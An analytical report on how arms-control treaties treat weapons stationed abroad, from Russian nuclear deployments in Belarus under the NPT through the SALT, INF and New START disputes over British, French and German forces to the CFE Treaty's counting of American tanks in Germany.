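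Some Western officials have backed the claims. American intelligence officials said in July 2023 that they had "no reason to doubt" Putin's statement, and Lithuania's defence minister and others confirmed a deployment in March 2024. But the Federation of American Scientists could not tell whether the 2024 confirmations referred to warheads or only to launchers. Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, thought in December 2024 that Belarus most likely had no warheads. He expected Russia to keep the warheads in central storage, with the nearest site in Russia's Bryansk province, according to Pozirk's *UN researcher doubts presence of Russian nukes in Belarus*.

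After the 2026 exercise, OSW concluded that it was still impossible to determine from the available information whether Russia had moved real warheads into Belarus. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Lida Shuffle* (2026) points out that the Belarusian Su-25 attack aircraft in the exercise carried objects under their wings that were far smaller than the practice bombs seen in 2024 or any known Russian weapon of this class.

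Lewis and two colleagues identified Krichev-6, a disused airfield five kilometres from the Russian border, as the likely Oreshnik base. Their main clue was a rebuilt railhead of the kind Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces use. In September 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence chief said that the Russian 101st Missile Brigade, which has the Oreshnik, was in Belarus, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus*. Centrum.cz's *Zelenskyj varuje* noted in October that the number of launchers, and whether they had complete missiles, remained unconfirmed.

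These uncertainties would matter a great deal under a numerical treaty that counted warheads against the host country. Belarus's total could be anything from zero to several dozen, and inspectors would need access to the Asipovichy depot to determine it. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,794 warheads for shorter-range forces. If the treaty instead counted these against their owner worldwide, moving fifty to Asipovichy would not change Russia's total.

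A host account could also miss the arrangement. Kristensen and colleagues think Belarusian aircraft would probably collect their bombs in Russia on the way to their targets. In that case, Belarus would host no bombs in peacetime, and the handover to a Belarusian pilot would happen in Russia.

### Russia's argument and its earlier accusation

Neither Russia nor Belarus has published a long legal defence. Putin argued in March 2023 that the United States had for decades stationed nuclear weapons with its allies and trained their pilots to use them, and that Russia would do the same "without violating our obligations". He also said, in the interview quoted in Kyiv Independent's *Putin threatens to place tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus*, that Russia was deploying the weapons and "not transferring" them, which is the same argument NATO makes.

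An expert interviewed in Meduza's *Just the latest escalation* (2023) accepted that argument. Because Russian troops would guard the warheads, the expert thought Russia was not formally violating the treaty and Belarus would not become a nuclear power. The expert also called Putin "clearly inconsistent", because the deployment contradicted a declaration he had signed with China earlier that month.

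The conflict with Russia's position at the NPT conferences is more serious. In 2015 Russia objected to NATO's training of allied crews and to its joint nuclear planning, but it has since trained Belarusian crews. The Arms Control Association's *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations* reports that, according to Belarus's chief of staff, the two armies practised planning the use of these weapons in their Zapad exercise of September 2025. If Russia's 2015 objection was right, its own arrangement breaches Article I and puts Belarus in breach of Article II. Russia should withdraw the objection if such training and planning are lawful, but it has not done so.

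Russia could make the narrower claim that NATO governments cannot consistently defend the stationing of US nuclear weapons in Germany and condemn the stationing of Russian ones in Belarus. That claim is sound, and it does not require Russia to say that either arrangement is lawful. But it does not answer states that have always objected to both arrangements, and one party's breach would not excuse another's.

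Putin's argument also doesn't address what would happen in a war. The Su-25s and Iskanders are Belarusian, so using them for a nuclear strike would require Russian troops to hand over an armed weapon. According to Lewis, an Iskander launch unit would meet a Russian warhead unit in the field, where the warhead would be fitted to the missile and the missile then loaded onto the launcher. At some point after that, a Belarusian crew would have the weapon. Russia could adopt the American exception for war and cite Gromyko's reported agreement to a version of it. But Russia has been at war in Ukraine since 2022. Read literally, the American wording of 1967 would already have freed it to give nuclear weapons to Belarus, which no NATO government is likely to accept.

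### The two arrangements compared

| Feature | American bombs in NATO countries | Russian weapons in Belarus |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime custody | American units guard the bombs at bases in the host countries | The Russian defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate keeps the warheads, in Russia or possibly at Asipovichy |
| Delivery vehicles | Allied fighter jets; American jets at some bases | Belarusian Su-25s and Iskanders; Oreshniks in a Russian brigade |
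| Consultation | Nuclear Planning Group, with every NATO member except France | Between the two governments; their representatives review the 2024 treaty at least twice a year |
| Host's say over use | Can refuse to fly the mission; cannot release the bombs | Unpublished procedure under Article 6 |
| Legal basis | Bilateral stockpile agreements and the American reading of the NPT | Agreement of 2023, security treaty of 2024 and Putin's appeal to NATO practice |
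| History before the NPT | Sharing since 1954 | None as a separate state; Soviet weapons stood there when Belarus was a Soviet republic |

Russia's arrangement with Belarus and NATO's nuclear sharing are similar enough in custody that a rule based on peacetime control would have to treat them alike. If Russia's warheads are still in Bryansk, its peacetime position is easier to defend than NATO's, because Russia has not stationed any warheads abroad and the NPT does not restrict the supply of aircraft and missiles without warheads. However, the Russian and Belarusian presidents both say that the warheads are in Belarus.

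The accounts conflict most on how much say Belarus has over the weapons' use. In December 2024, Pozirk's *Putin, Łukašenka sign agreement on security guarantees* reported a claim that the two presidents each have "their own red buttons". The Jamestown Foundation's *New Security Arrangements Between Moscow and Minsk Cement Russia’s Influence (Part 2)* holds that the Kremlin alone commands the weapons and that Belarus has no authority to veto their use. Putin has reportedly said that Russia will keep operational control of the Oreshnik while Belarus may choose targets.

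A Belarusian veto over the use of Russian nuclear weapons would not give Belarus a nuclear weapon, just as Germany's ability to ground its jets does not give Germany one. The ability to launch without Moscow's consent would, but no independent evidence suggests that Lukashenko has it. The Oreshnik's crews are Russian, so Russia could fire it from Belarus without handing anything over to Belarusian forces. That makes it the least troublesome of the three systems under the NPT, although it has by far the longest range.

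The clearest difference between the NATO and Belarus arrangements is their history. NATO's nuclear sharing began before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Russia's arrangement with Belarus dates from 2023. Soviet deployments in Eastern Europe also predated the treaty, but they had ended long before the Belarus arrangement began.

### Reactions

Western governments have mostly treated the deployment as a threat to European security. The United States first said in 2023 that it would monitor the implications and saw no reason to adjust its own strategic nuclear posture. A legal complaint is harder for NATO to make, because its members deny that peacetime stationing in Belgium is a transfer and so cannot consistently call it one in Belarus. They could still object to a new arrangement on political grounds. Ukraine went further during the 2026 drills, saying that Russia was "de facto legitimising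 the proliferation of nuclear weapons worldwide" (Taha 2026, *Belarus launches drills involving Russian nuclear weapons*).

Belarus's foreign minister, Maxim Ryzhenkov, said in November 2026 that the deployment of tactical nuclear weapons and the Oreshnik was a "forced measure", taken jointly with Russia because European Union countries were militarising. Mironov (2026) reported the remarks for a Russian state news site in *В МИД Белоруссии объяснили размещение "Орешника" в республике*. In them, Ryzhenkov explained why Belarus wanted the weapons but did not address Article II.

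In a 2022 statement, the Non-Aligned Movement, which includes Belarus, condemned both suppliers and hosts of shared nuclear weapons. The statement therefore applies to Russia and Belarus without any change.

Some campaigners reach the same conclusion about both alliances. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy's *Three Issues Confronting the Non-Proliferation/Disarmament Regime* (2023) also cites the 2010 Review Conference, where all parties promised to pursue policies "fully compatible" with the treaty. The American group argues that a plan to break the treaty in wartime cannot meet that standard. This argument would answer the defence that no breach occurs until war begins, but only for readers who already reject the wartime exception.

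### How an exception for one alliance spreads

The American answers of 1967 were meant to protect NATO, but their reasoning depends on ownership and control, not alliance membership, so any of the five nuclear-weapon states can use it. NATO's arrangement has no special status for being older, because the treaty has no clause that protects existing practices and bars new ones. To exempt only NATO, the drafters would have had to name it or set a cut-off date, and the Soviet Union would probably not have signed a treaty that did either.

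Recent changes in the West make it even harder to defend nuclear sharing as a relic of the 1950s. In June 2025 Britain announced that it would buy 12 F-35A jets and use them to join NATO's nuclear mission, for which they would carry American bombs. American authorities have not confirmed reports from that summer that such bombs had already returned to Britain. Because Britain is a nuclear-weapon state, Article II does not apply to it, but Article I still bars the United States from transferring a weapon to it. If France's planned nuclear cooperation with eight European partners came to include basing French weapons abroad, France would also have to argue that it kept control of the weapons, but it could not claim, as NATO does, that its practice is older than the treaty.

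The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy warned in 2023 that failing to condemn the Belarus arrangement could lead to similar ones in Asia and the Middle East. Japan had already debated sharing American weapons after its former prime minister Shinzo Abe proposed it. If Japan hosted them under American control, Russia could not object without abandoning the argument it used to defend the Belarus arrangement.

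## Forward-based systems and allied forces in the SALT and INF talks

When the United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969, they had to decide whether nuclear weapons stationed abroad should count toward a numerical limit. Under the NPT, governments argue about whether a state may station them abroad at all. Soviet negotiators wanted to count American aircraft based in or near Europe, known as forward-based systems, and later the missiles of Britain and France. The United States refused both times, and the Soviet Union then claimed a higher limit for itself as compensation.

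### Two definitions of "strategic"

The talks covered "strategic" weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union defined the word differently. According to a history of the talks published by Russian Life (2007), Soviet negotiators wanted to include any American or Soviet weapon that could reach the other side's territory. The United States wanted to include only weapons of intercontinental range.

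An American F-111 bomber based in England could reach Soviet territory. A Soviet SS-4 missile, with a range of about 2,000 km, could hit London from the western Soviet Union but could not reach the United States. The Soviet definition included the bomber but not the missile, while the American definition left out both. The Soviet definition favoured Moscow because America's main allies were close to the Soviet Union, while the Soviet Union's allies were mostly its own neighbours, far from the United States. A Soviet medium-range missile would have qualified only if it were based somewhere like Cuba, where Moscow had placed such missiles in 1962.

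The two definitions also treat stationing differently. An F-111 has the same range in England as in Texas, so moving it does not change its status under the American definition. Under the Soviet definition, the United States could have removed the bomber from the count by flying it home, then flown it back in a crisis.

Another reason American officials refused was that the aircraft were in Europe to defend allies against Soviet forces, including medium-range missiles that the Soviet definition would have left unlimited. If both countries had the same ceiling, the United States would have had to give up a missile or bomber elsewhere for every bomber it kept in England.

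Deciding which aircraft to count would also have been hard, because many could carry either conventional or nuclear bombs. In a discussion recorded in a CIA-released document, Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard said that only about 100 of several hundred such aircraft might be dedicated to nuclear use. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added that the others could switch to a nuclear role in about an hour. A limit on dedicated aircraft would therefore have missed most of those available for a nuclear strike. Covering the rest would have meant limiting many aircraft with mainly conventional missions.

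### SALT I and the Soviet statement of May 1972

The SALT I Interim Agreement of 26 May 1972 froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) (Federation of American Scientists, *Interim Agreement*, 1972). The parties defined these missiles by range, as those that could fly farther than the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. The agreement set no limit on aircraft.

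It did limit missile submarines, and it counted them against their owner wherever they were based. American submarines that operated from Holy Loch in Scotland therefore counted toward the American total.

| SALT I | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based ICBM launchers (American count; the agreement gives no totals) | 1,054 | About 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers before replacements | 656 | 740 |
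| Maximum submarine missile launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Maximum modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

Each side could reach its maximum number of submarine launchers only by retiring older launchers. The United States would have had to replace 54 older ICBM launchers (Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

In a unilateral statement on 17 May 1972, nine days before the signing, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said the Soviet Union accepted that the United States and its NATO allies together had up to 50 modern missile submarines with up to 800 launchers, including 41 American submarines with 656 launchers. This left nine submarines with 144 launchers for the allies, which matched the four submarines Britain had and the five France had built or planned, each with 16 launchers.

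Semenov said the Soviet Union would have the right to a corresponding increase if the allies exceeded the number of submarines they had in service or under construction at signature. The Soviet limit would then have depended on British and French decisions that the United States did not control. Semenov also objected to American submarine bases abroad, saying that the agreed numbers "only partially" compensated for the imbalance in submarine deployment and that later talks should deal with closing those bases.

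His numbers were inconsistent with the agreement, which allowed the United States up to 44 submarines and 710 launchers. With the nine allied submarines, the Western total could have reached 53 submarines and 854 launchers, more than the 50 and 800 he said Moscow accepted, even if the allies built nothing more.

The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, replied on 24 May that the United States "does not accept the validity of the considerations in that statement". Both men repeated their positions on the day of the signing. By objecting at once, Smith avoided weakening the American position through silence, as Moscow had weakened its own on the NPT.

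It is unclear whether the higher Soviet limits were tacit compensation for American aircraft and allied submarines. Semenov's statement shows that Moscow regarded the submarine limits as partial compensation for allied submarines and American bases, but not that Washington agreed. Another explanation for the unequal totals is that the agreement largely froze forces at existing levels, and the Soviet Union had more missile launchers in service or under construction. The agreement also left out heavy bombers and the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States was ahead in both.

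The Nixon White House's *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) predicted that critics of the totals would say the agreement "ratifies not parity but Soviet superiority" and that the United States had only its forward-based systems and allied forces left to bargain with in the next round. In September 1972 Congress asked the president to seek a later treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union.

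### Vladivostok and SALT II

President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed at Vladivostok in November 1974 that each side could have a total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. Up to 1,320 of them could be launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Brezhnev dropped the demand to count forward-based systems. The SALT II treaty of June 1979 kept the totals equal and called for a later reduction to 2,250. It did not count American aircraft in Europe or British and French forces, and it barred each side from circumventing its limits through other states.

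The argument about tacit compensation continued after the two sides agreed to equal totals, because SALT II let the Soviet Union keep 308 launchers for very large "heavy" ICBMs and barred the United States from building any. At the Vladivostok meeting, the United States had accepted that the Soviet Union would keep these missiles, and Brezhnev had given way on forward-based systems. The timing suggests a trade, but the agreed terms did not link the two. The United States also had no plans for missiles of that size, so it gave up less than one would think from the numbers.

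In the dispute over a Soviet bomber that NATO called the Backfire, each government used the other's definition of "strategic" because it helped its own case. American negotiators wanted to count the bomber because it could reach the United States under some conditions, for example if it refuelled in flight. Soviet negotiators replied that it was a medium-range aircraft. The two sides settled the matter outside the treaty in 1979, when Brezhnev gave President Jimmy Carter a written assurance that the Soviet Union would not give the bomber intercontinental capability or increase the number it built each year.

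SALT II never entered into force, and the Soviet Union returned to forward-based systems when talks on medium-range weapons began in 1981.

### British and French missiles in the INF talks

The range limit that kept American aircraft out of SALT also kept out Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe. In 1977 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. According to Geiger's *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option*, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, warned in the same year that the build-up was undermining NATO's deterrence just as SALT II was approaching. On 12 December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 108 American Pershing II launchers and 464 American ground-launched cruise missiles from late 1983 unless negotiations made this unnecessary.

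NATO did not complete the plan. By November 1987 the United States had deployed all 108 Pershing IIs in West Germany but only 256 cruise missiles across West Germany, Britain, Italy and Belgium, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* defines a "basing country" as one that hosted the parties' missiles, their launchers or the associated support structures alone. The Netherlands was therefore the fifth basing country, although it never received its missiles. All five agreed to Soviet inspections on their territory.

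In Geneva, Soviet negotiators wanted to count British and French nuclear forces "as though they were forces of the United States", in the words of the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988). Their early proposals would have reduced NATO and the Soviet Union to 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft each in Europe, with British and French weapons included in NATO's total. In December 1982 the new Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to keep only as many missiles in Europe as Britain and France had. Those two countries had 162, with 64 on British submarines, 80 on French submarines and 18 in French silos. Semenov had wanted compensation for the same 144 submarine missiles ten years earlier.

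The United States would have had no missiles of this class in Europe under Andropov's offer. The choice between counting missiles and counting warheads also mattered, because the 162 Soviet missiles could carry 486 warheads if they were all SS-20s.

The Soviet Union argued that a British missile could destroy a Soviet city as surely as an American one, and that Britain and France belonged to the alliance it expected to fight. The United States answered that the talks were bilateral and that it could not bargain away weapons it did not own or command. West Germany had another reason to worry, because it could not be sure that Britain or France would risk destruction by firing their missiles to defend it. If British and French missiles had filled the Western quota, West Germany would have lost the American missiles meant to reassure it.

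Both arguments have some force because Moscow was asking which weapons endangered it, while Washington was asking which weapons a treaty it signed could limit. Britain and France could have resolved the dispute by joining the talks and accepting limits on their own forces, but neither wanted to while the American and Soviet arsenals were so much larger than theirs.

The negotiators eventually avoided the question by setting the limit at zero. President Ronald Reagan had proposed this in November 1981, offering to cancel the American deployments if the Soviet Union eliminated its intermediate-range missiles. Moscow rejected the offer and walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in outline to remove the longer-range INF missiles from Europe but let each side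 keep 100 warheads on its own territory outside Europe. For the Soviet Union, this meant 33 SS-20s east of the Urals. In July 1987, Gorbachev agreed to give up those missiles too.

The Soviet Union could not claim a larger quota as compensation for British and French missiles under a treaty that gave neither party a quota. But those missiles still threatened it, and it could have refused to disarm while they remained. The outcome depended on Gorbachev's decision to stop insisting on compensation. He also accepted unequal cuts. The Los Angeles Times listed 683 Soviet missiles with 1,565 warheads for destruction, and 364 American missiles with one warhead each. France kept its 18 silo-based missiles, which were of the type the treaty banned, because the ban covered only the United States and the Soviet Union.

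### The German Pershing IA missiles

West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles were harder to classify than British missiles, which had a clear owner. The West German air force owned and operated the Pershings, but their warheads belonged to the United States, which kept custody and control of them. The missile could fly about 750 km, far enough to reach the Vistula in Poland. It was already outdated, and Geiger writes that its service life would have ended in the early 1990s.

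The Soviet Union brought up these missiles late in the talks. In mid-April 1987, Secretary of State George Shultz told NATO that nobody in Moscow had asked him about them. Later that month, the Soviet negotiator Alexei Obukhov demanded that they be included when he presented a draft treaty, although the draft itself did not mention them.

The United States replied that the missiles were German and that the treaty would not affect its established cooperation with allies. That summer, Time reported that Moscow was more concerned with the American warheads than with the German missiles. The draft treaty dealt with missiles and launchers, which favoured the American argument.

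In 1967 the United States interpreted the NPT as allowing West Germany to own the missile because the warhead was American. In 1987 it said that the INF Treaty did not cover the weapon because the missile was German. Each interpretation fitted its treaty, but together they meant that the weapon was counted as neither state's.

In July 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, complained to a German delegation that when Soviet officials asked about the missiles, the Americans said they were German, while the Germans said that the warheads were American and that Bonn was not a party to the talks. The owner rule also meant that the same type of missile could be banned or permitted depending on who owned it. The treaty lists the Pershing IA among the American missiles to be destroyed, because the United States still had some of its own.

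The allies were reluctant to make an exception to this rule. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, opposed giving up the German missiles because she expected the Soviet Union to demand the same of British and French forces next. German conservatives made the same argument. The West German government said in July that it would keep the missiles as long as it faced superior Soviet conventional forces, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

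Washington publicly backed Bonn, but German diplomats in Geneva privately concluded that the Americans wanted West Germany to solve the problem for them. Shevardnadze had already asked what would help Bonn give up the missiles "voluntarily". On 18 August the Soviet ambassador visited the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, on holiday in France and relayed a confidential suggestion that Bonn take the initiative.

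Chancellor Helmut Kohl did so on 26 August, without consulting his NATO allies. He promised not to modernise the missiles and eventually to dismantle them if four conditions were met. A White House statement of the same day, published by the Reagan Library (1987), lists them:

- the United States and the Soviet Union agree to eliminate their own INF missiles worldwide;
- they settle the remaining questions of verification to everyone's satisfaction;
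- the treaty enters into force;
- the two countries actually destroy the missiles on schedule.

The statement also said that the German missiles "have not been and will not be" a subject of American-Soviet negotiations.

Kohl's promise covered only the missiles, and Moscow still wanted an American commitment on their warheads. The Los Angeles Times' *Would Remove Warheads on Pershings* (1987) reported the State Department's statement of 2 September that the United States would withdraw the warheads once Bonn had retired the missiles, but would not negotiate about them with Moscow. Washington and Moscow nevertheless put a commitment in the treaty documents, in wording that mentioned neither West Germany nor its missiles.

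The commitment is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987). It concerns reentry vehicles, the casings that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. The White House explained to the Senate how it would work:

1. The United States and the Soviet Union would destroy all their own missiles at least 15 days before the end of the treaty's three-year elimination period.
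2. This would meet Kohl's conditions and end the American-German cooperation on the Pershing IA.
3. In the last 15 days, the United States would bring home the reentry vehicles "released from existing programs of cooperation" by a "unilateral decision", and destroy them.

The United States therefore had to eliminate the reentry vehicles only once West Germany had released them. The White House told the Senate that Kohl's decision was "completely separate" from the treaty and not legally binding on its parties. If a later chancellor had kept the missiles, Moscow could not have accused either Bonn or Washington of breaking the treaty on that ground alone. The protocol also allowed the United States to remove the nuclear device before crushing the casing, so it did not have to destroy the device itself.

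Between April 1990 and the autumn of 1991, West Germany kept Kohl's promise by sending the missiles to the United States for destruction. According to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, a study by Wolfgang Richter, the agreement became possible only after Kohl's declaration. Because of the declaration, his Bavarian sister party withdrew its ministers from the cabinet for some weeks.

The owner rule also exempted missiles owned by Soviet allies. In 1990 it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23s, a Soviet missile type that the treaty banned. The United States complained that Moscow had concealed the transfers during the negotiations. But if the missiles belonged to the allies, they were outside the treaty for the same reason as the German Pershings. Like the Pershings, they were eventually disposed of through unilateral decisions. The treaty lapsed in August 2019 (Congressional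 Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019).

### Russia's demand after New START

Russia now wants British and French forces included in any successor to New START. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov argued in early 2026 that Russia cannot ignore the two countries' arsenals when it assesses the American threat, because both are American allies with mutual obligations under NATO (Kommersant, 2026). In February, Andrei Kelin, Russia's ambassador in London, said any future nuclear talks must include both countries, and pointed to British plans to add about 60 warheads (RIA Novosti, 2026). In December, Alexei Meshkov, a senior member of Russia's upper house and a former ambassador to France, said future reductions should be based on the sum of all Western forces (Vesti, 2026).

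Asking Britain and France to join the talks is different from asking that their weapons be counted with America's. If they joined, each could negotiate its own limit. Meshkov's sum would instead combine American, British and French weapons into one total to set against Russia's. Outside estimates in recent years have put the British and French arsenals at about 500 warheads combined. If all of these counted toward New START's old limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, the United States could deploy only about 1,050 of its own.

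Meshkov defended the demand by saying that the British and French arsenals grew while Russia and the United States were reducing theirs. This is misleading for the period since the Cold War, because the British and French arsenals are both well below their peaks, although Britain raised the ceiling on its warhead stockpile in 2021. Lavrov's argument from alliance obligations is stronger, but it applies less well to France, which does not take part in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, than to Britain, which does and also plans to carry American nuclear bombs on its own aircraft.

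The United States, by contrast, wants to add China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in February that any nuclear agreement must include China, the United States and Russia to be legitimate, as quoted in Fakti.bg's *Any nuclear arms treaty must include the United States, China and Russia*. China has refused, according to Lavrov, because the American and Russian arsenals are far larger than its own. In August a source told Kommersant that no American-Russian dialogue was under way and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals.

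The 1987 solution, a limit of zero, would be hard to repeat. None of these governments proposes to give up all its long-range weapons, so a successor to New START would have to set a limit above zero, and Russia could again ask for a larger share to offset British and French forces.

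## Stationed forces under the 1990 CFE Treaty

SALT and the INF Treaty left out most allied and forward-based weapons, but the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe counted stationed weapons against their owner. An American tank in Germany counted toward the United States' limit in Europe and the combined limit for NATO's members, but not toward Germany's limit. The treaty no longer restrains either side.

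Tanks were easier to assign to a country than the bombs at Büchel. The US Army owned, guarded and crewed its tanks in Germany, while Germany provided only the territory and its consent. A rule based on ownership, custody or control would therefore have counted the tanks as American.

### What Article III counted

Under Article III, every battle tank, armoured combat vehicle, artillery piece, combat aircraft and attack helicopter on the parties' land between the Atlantic and the Urals counted unless an exception applied. The Federation of American Scientists hosts the American government's commentary on the treaty, and one part of it, FAS's *Article III*, lists seven exceptions:

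- equipment still in manufacture or related testing;
- equipment used only for research and development;
- historical collections;
- decommissioned equipment awaiting disposal;
- equipment awaiting export or re-export, or under refurbishment for it;
- armoured combat vehicles and multi-purpose attack helicopters that belong to internal security forces;
- equipment crossing the area on its way from one outside location to another, for up to seven days.

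Foreign ownership is not one of the exemptions. The tanks of an American unit based in Bavaria counted, but American tanks passing through Germany on their way from Texas to the Persian Gulf would not have counted if they left within a week.

A state also had to use the exceptions in line with its normal practice. For example, if it had always kept about 50 tanks for research, it could not suddenly declare 500.

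The Soviet Union disputed the rule's scope almost at once. It had transferred three motorised rifle divisions to its navy, and it argued that the treaty did not cover tanks and guns held by naval infantry, coastal defence and some other forces. The other 21 signatories disagreed, and the dispute delayed ratification for months. In June 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to cut its other forces by the number of ground weapons in its naval units. It also accepted that weapons based in the treaty area would count whichever service held them, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991).

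A bigger gap was that the treaty did not apply east of the Urals. According to FAS's *CFE Chronology*, the Soviet Union moved 57,300 pieces of equipment there before the signing. It later promised to eliminate at least 14,500 of them, but that was a political promise outside the treaty.

### Group ceilings and nested zones

Article IV set the same ceilings for NATO and the Warsaw Pact: 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters each. The treaty calls each alliance a "group of States Parties" because French negotiators objected to naming the alliances and persuaded the others to use this term, according to a history of the American inspection agency on the FAS website.

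Each group could keep at most 16,500 of its 20,000 tanks in active units and had to put the rest in designated storage sites. Article IV set lower limits for three zones, each inside the next, and Article V added a limit for the northern and southern flanks.

| Area | Western group's territory | Eastern group's territory | Tank limit for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central zone | Belgium, Germany, Luxembourg, Netherlands | Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland | 7,500 active |
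| Next zone, including the central zone | Adds Britain, Denmark, France, Italy | Adds four western Soviet military districts | 10,300 active |
| Largest inner zone, including both | Adds Portugal, Spain | Adds the Moscow and Volga-Ural districts | 15,300, of which 11,800 active |
| Flanks, outside all three | Greece, Iceland, Norway, Turkey | Bulgaria, Romania, four other Soviet districts | 4,700 active |
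| Whole area | All | All | 20,000, of which 16,500 active |

The zones were meant to reduce forces on the central front without letting them build up on the flanks, according to FAS's *Letter of Transmittal*, which sent the treaty to the Senate. Armoured vehicles and artillery had similar limits. Aircraft and helicopters were subject only to the overall ceiling, because they move too easily for anyone to verify where they are based.

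The treaty counted a tank toward the total of its owner's group, even if the tank stood on the other group's territory. This mattered in November 1990 because Soviet forces were still in the former East Germany, which was now part of a NATO country. Under the wording of Article IV, their tanks belonged in the Eastern group's central-zone total. Those forces had withdrawn by the time the limits took effect in November 1995.

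### The shares of individual states

A group ceiling alone would have let one state fill most of its group's quota. Article VI therefore limited each state to about a third of the equipment the treaty allowed in Europe, or 13,300 of 40,000 tanks. This "sufficiency rule" affected only the Soviet Union, since no other country had forces nearly that large in the area.

Group ceilings also left it unclear which state had broken the treaty if, for example, NATO's members together had 20,100 tanks. Article VII therefore required each state to agree its own maximum holdings within its group and then notify all the other states of them. FAS's *Article VI*, which also covers Article VII, explains that each state was responsible only for its own maximum. If American tanks in Germany had put the United States over its maximum, the United States would have been in breach, not Germany.

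NATO's members notified maximums that added up to 19,142 tanks, 858 below their ceiling. These included 4,006 for the United States and 4,166 for Germany. The Eastern group allocated all of its 20,000, including 13,150 to the Soviet Union.

One state could not automatically take over room that another left unused. If the United States had shipped 1,000 tanks home from Germany, Germany's maximum would have stayed at 4,166. To raise it, Germany would have had to consult its group and give all parties 90 days' notice. Once the group's spare room ran out, another member would also have had to lower its maximum by the same amount.

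States also had to break their maximums down by zone, so that the parties could identify the state responsible if a group exceeded a zonal limit. The breakdown did not have to separate active tanks from stored ones, although the central-zone limit covered only active tanks. The other parties would therefore have needed the annual declarations of actual holdings, as well as the notified maximums, to identify who had caused a breach of that limit.

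### American tanks in Germany

In November 1990 the United States had 5,904 tanks in the treaty area, according to *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991). Its maximum was 4,006, so it had to get rid of 1,898. Suppose it had then kept all 4,006 in active units in Germany, while Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands each kept their own maximum at home, also in active units.

1. The American maximum would be full, at 4,006 out of 4,006.
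2. The one-state limit of 13,300 would be a long way off.
3. NATO's members could all hold their maximums and remain under 20,000.
4. The central zone would be over its limit. The German, Belgian and Dutch maximums come to 5,243 (4,166 + 334 + 743), and the American tanks would bring the total to 9,249, which is 1,749 too many.

NATO would have had to put those 1,749 tanks in storage or move them to another zone, and British, French and Canadian tanks in Germany would have added to the excess. The deployment fit within both the owner's total and the group's total, but it exceeded the limit for the zone where the tanks were.

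The next table shows which limits one American tank would have counted toward in four situations.

| Limit | Active in Germany | Stored in Germany | Active in Italy | Active in Greece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American maximum, 4,006 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-state limit, 13,300 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NATO group total, 20,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NATO group, active units, 16,500 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
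| Largest inner zone, 15,300 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Largest inner zone, active units, 11,800 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Next zone, active units, 10,300 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Central zone, active units, 7,500 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Flanks, active units, 4,700 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Host's own maximum | No | No | No | No |

Storage was important to the United States, which planned to fly soldiers to Europe in a crisis and equip them from stocks already there. The treaty counted this equipment even though it had no crews. It also allowed a group to take no more than 550 tanks out of storage at once, and for no longer than 42 days.

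The United States could meet its limit without bringing any units home. The Congressional Budget Office pointed out, in a memorandum reprinted in *Some Reasonable and Decent Fences* with a speech by the chief American negotiator, Woolsey, that all 1,898 surplus tanks could come from reserve stocks in Europe. The United States could also give tanks to allies, and they would then count toward the new owner's limit. Greece already had 144 tanks more than its maximum, so for each American tank it received, it would have had to scrap one more of its old ones. NATO planned so many of these transfers that the Senate committee expected the United States to destroy no equipment.

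### The host's agreement and temporary deployments

Stationed tanks did not count against the host's limit, but Article IV(5) of the treaty barred any party from stationing conventional forces on another's territory without that state's agreement. Germany could therefore refuse American tanks altogether. If it accepted them, the treaty set no separate limit on how many could be in Germany. With German consent, NATO could have put its entire central-zone allowance of 7,500 active tanks there and none in Belgium or the Netherlands.

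On the flanks, however, the maximums of Greece, Turkey and Norway added up to 4,700 tanks, the entire flank limit. NATO also could not designate storage sites there. An ally could therefore station tanks permanently in Norway only if one of the three flank states held fewer than its maximum.

Article V allowed for reinforcement by letting each group temporarily exceed its flank limits by up to 459 tanks, 723 armoured combat vehicles and 420 artillery pieces. No single state could receive more than a third of these (153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 artillery pieces). The sending and receiving states both had to notify all the other parties of the numbers by the start of the deployment, and again within 30 days of the withdrawal.

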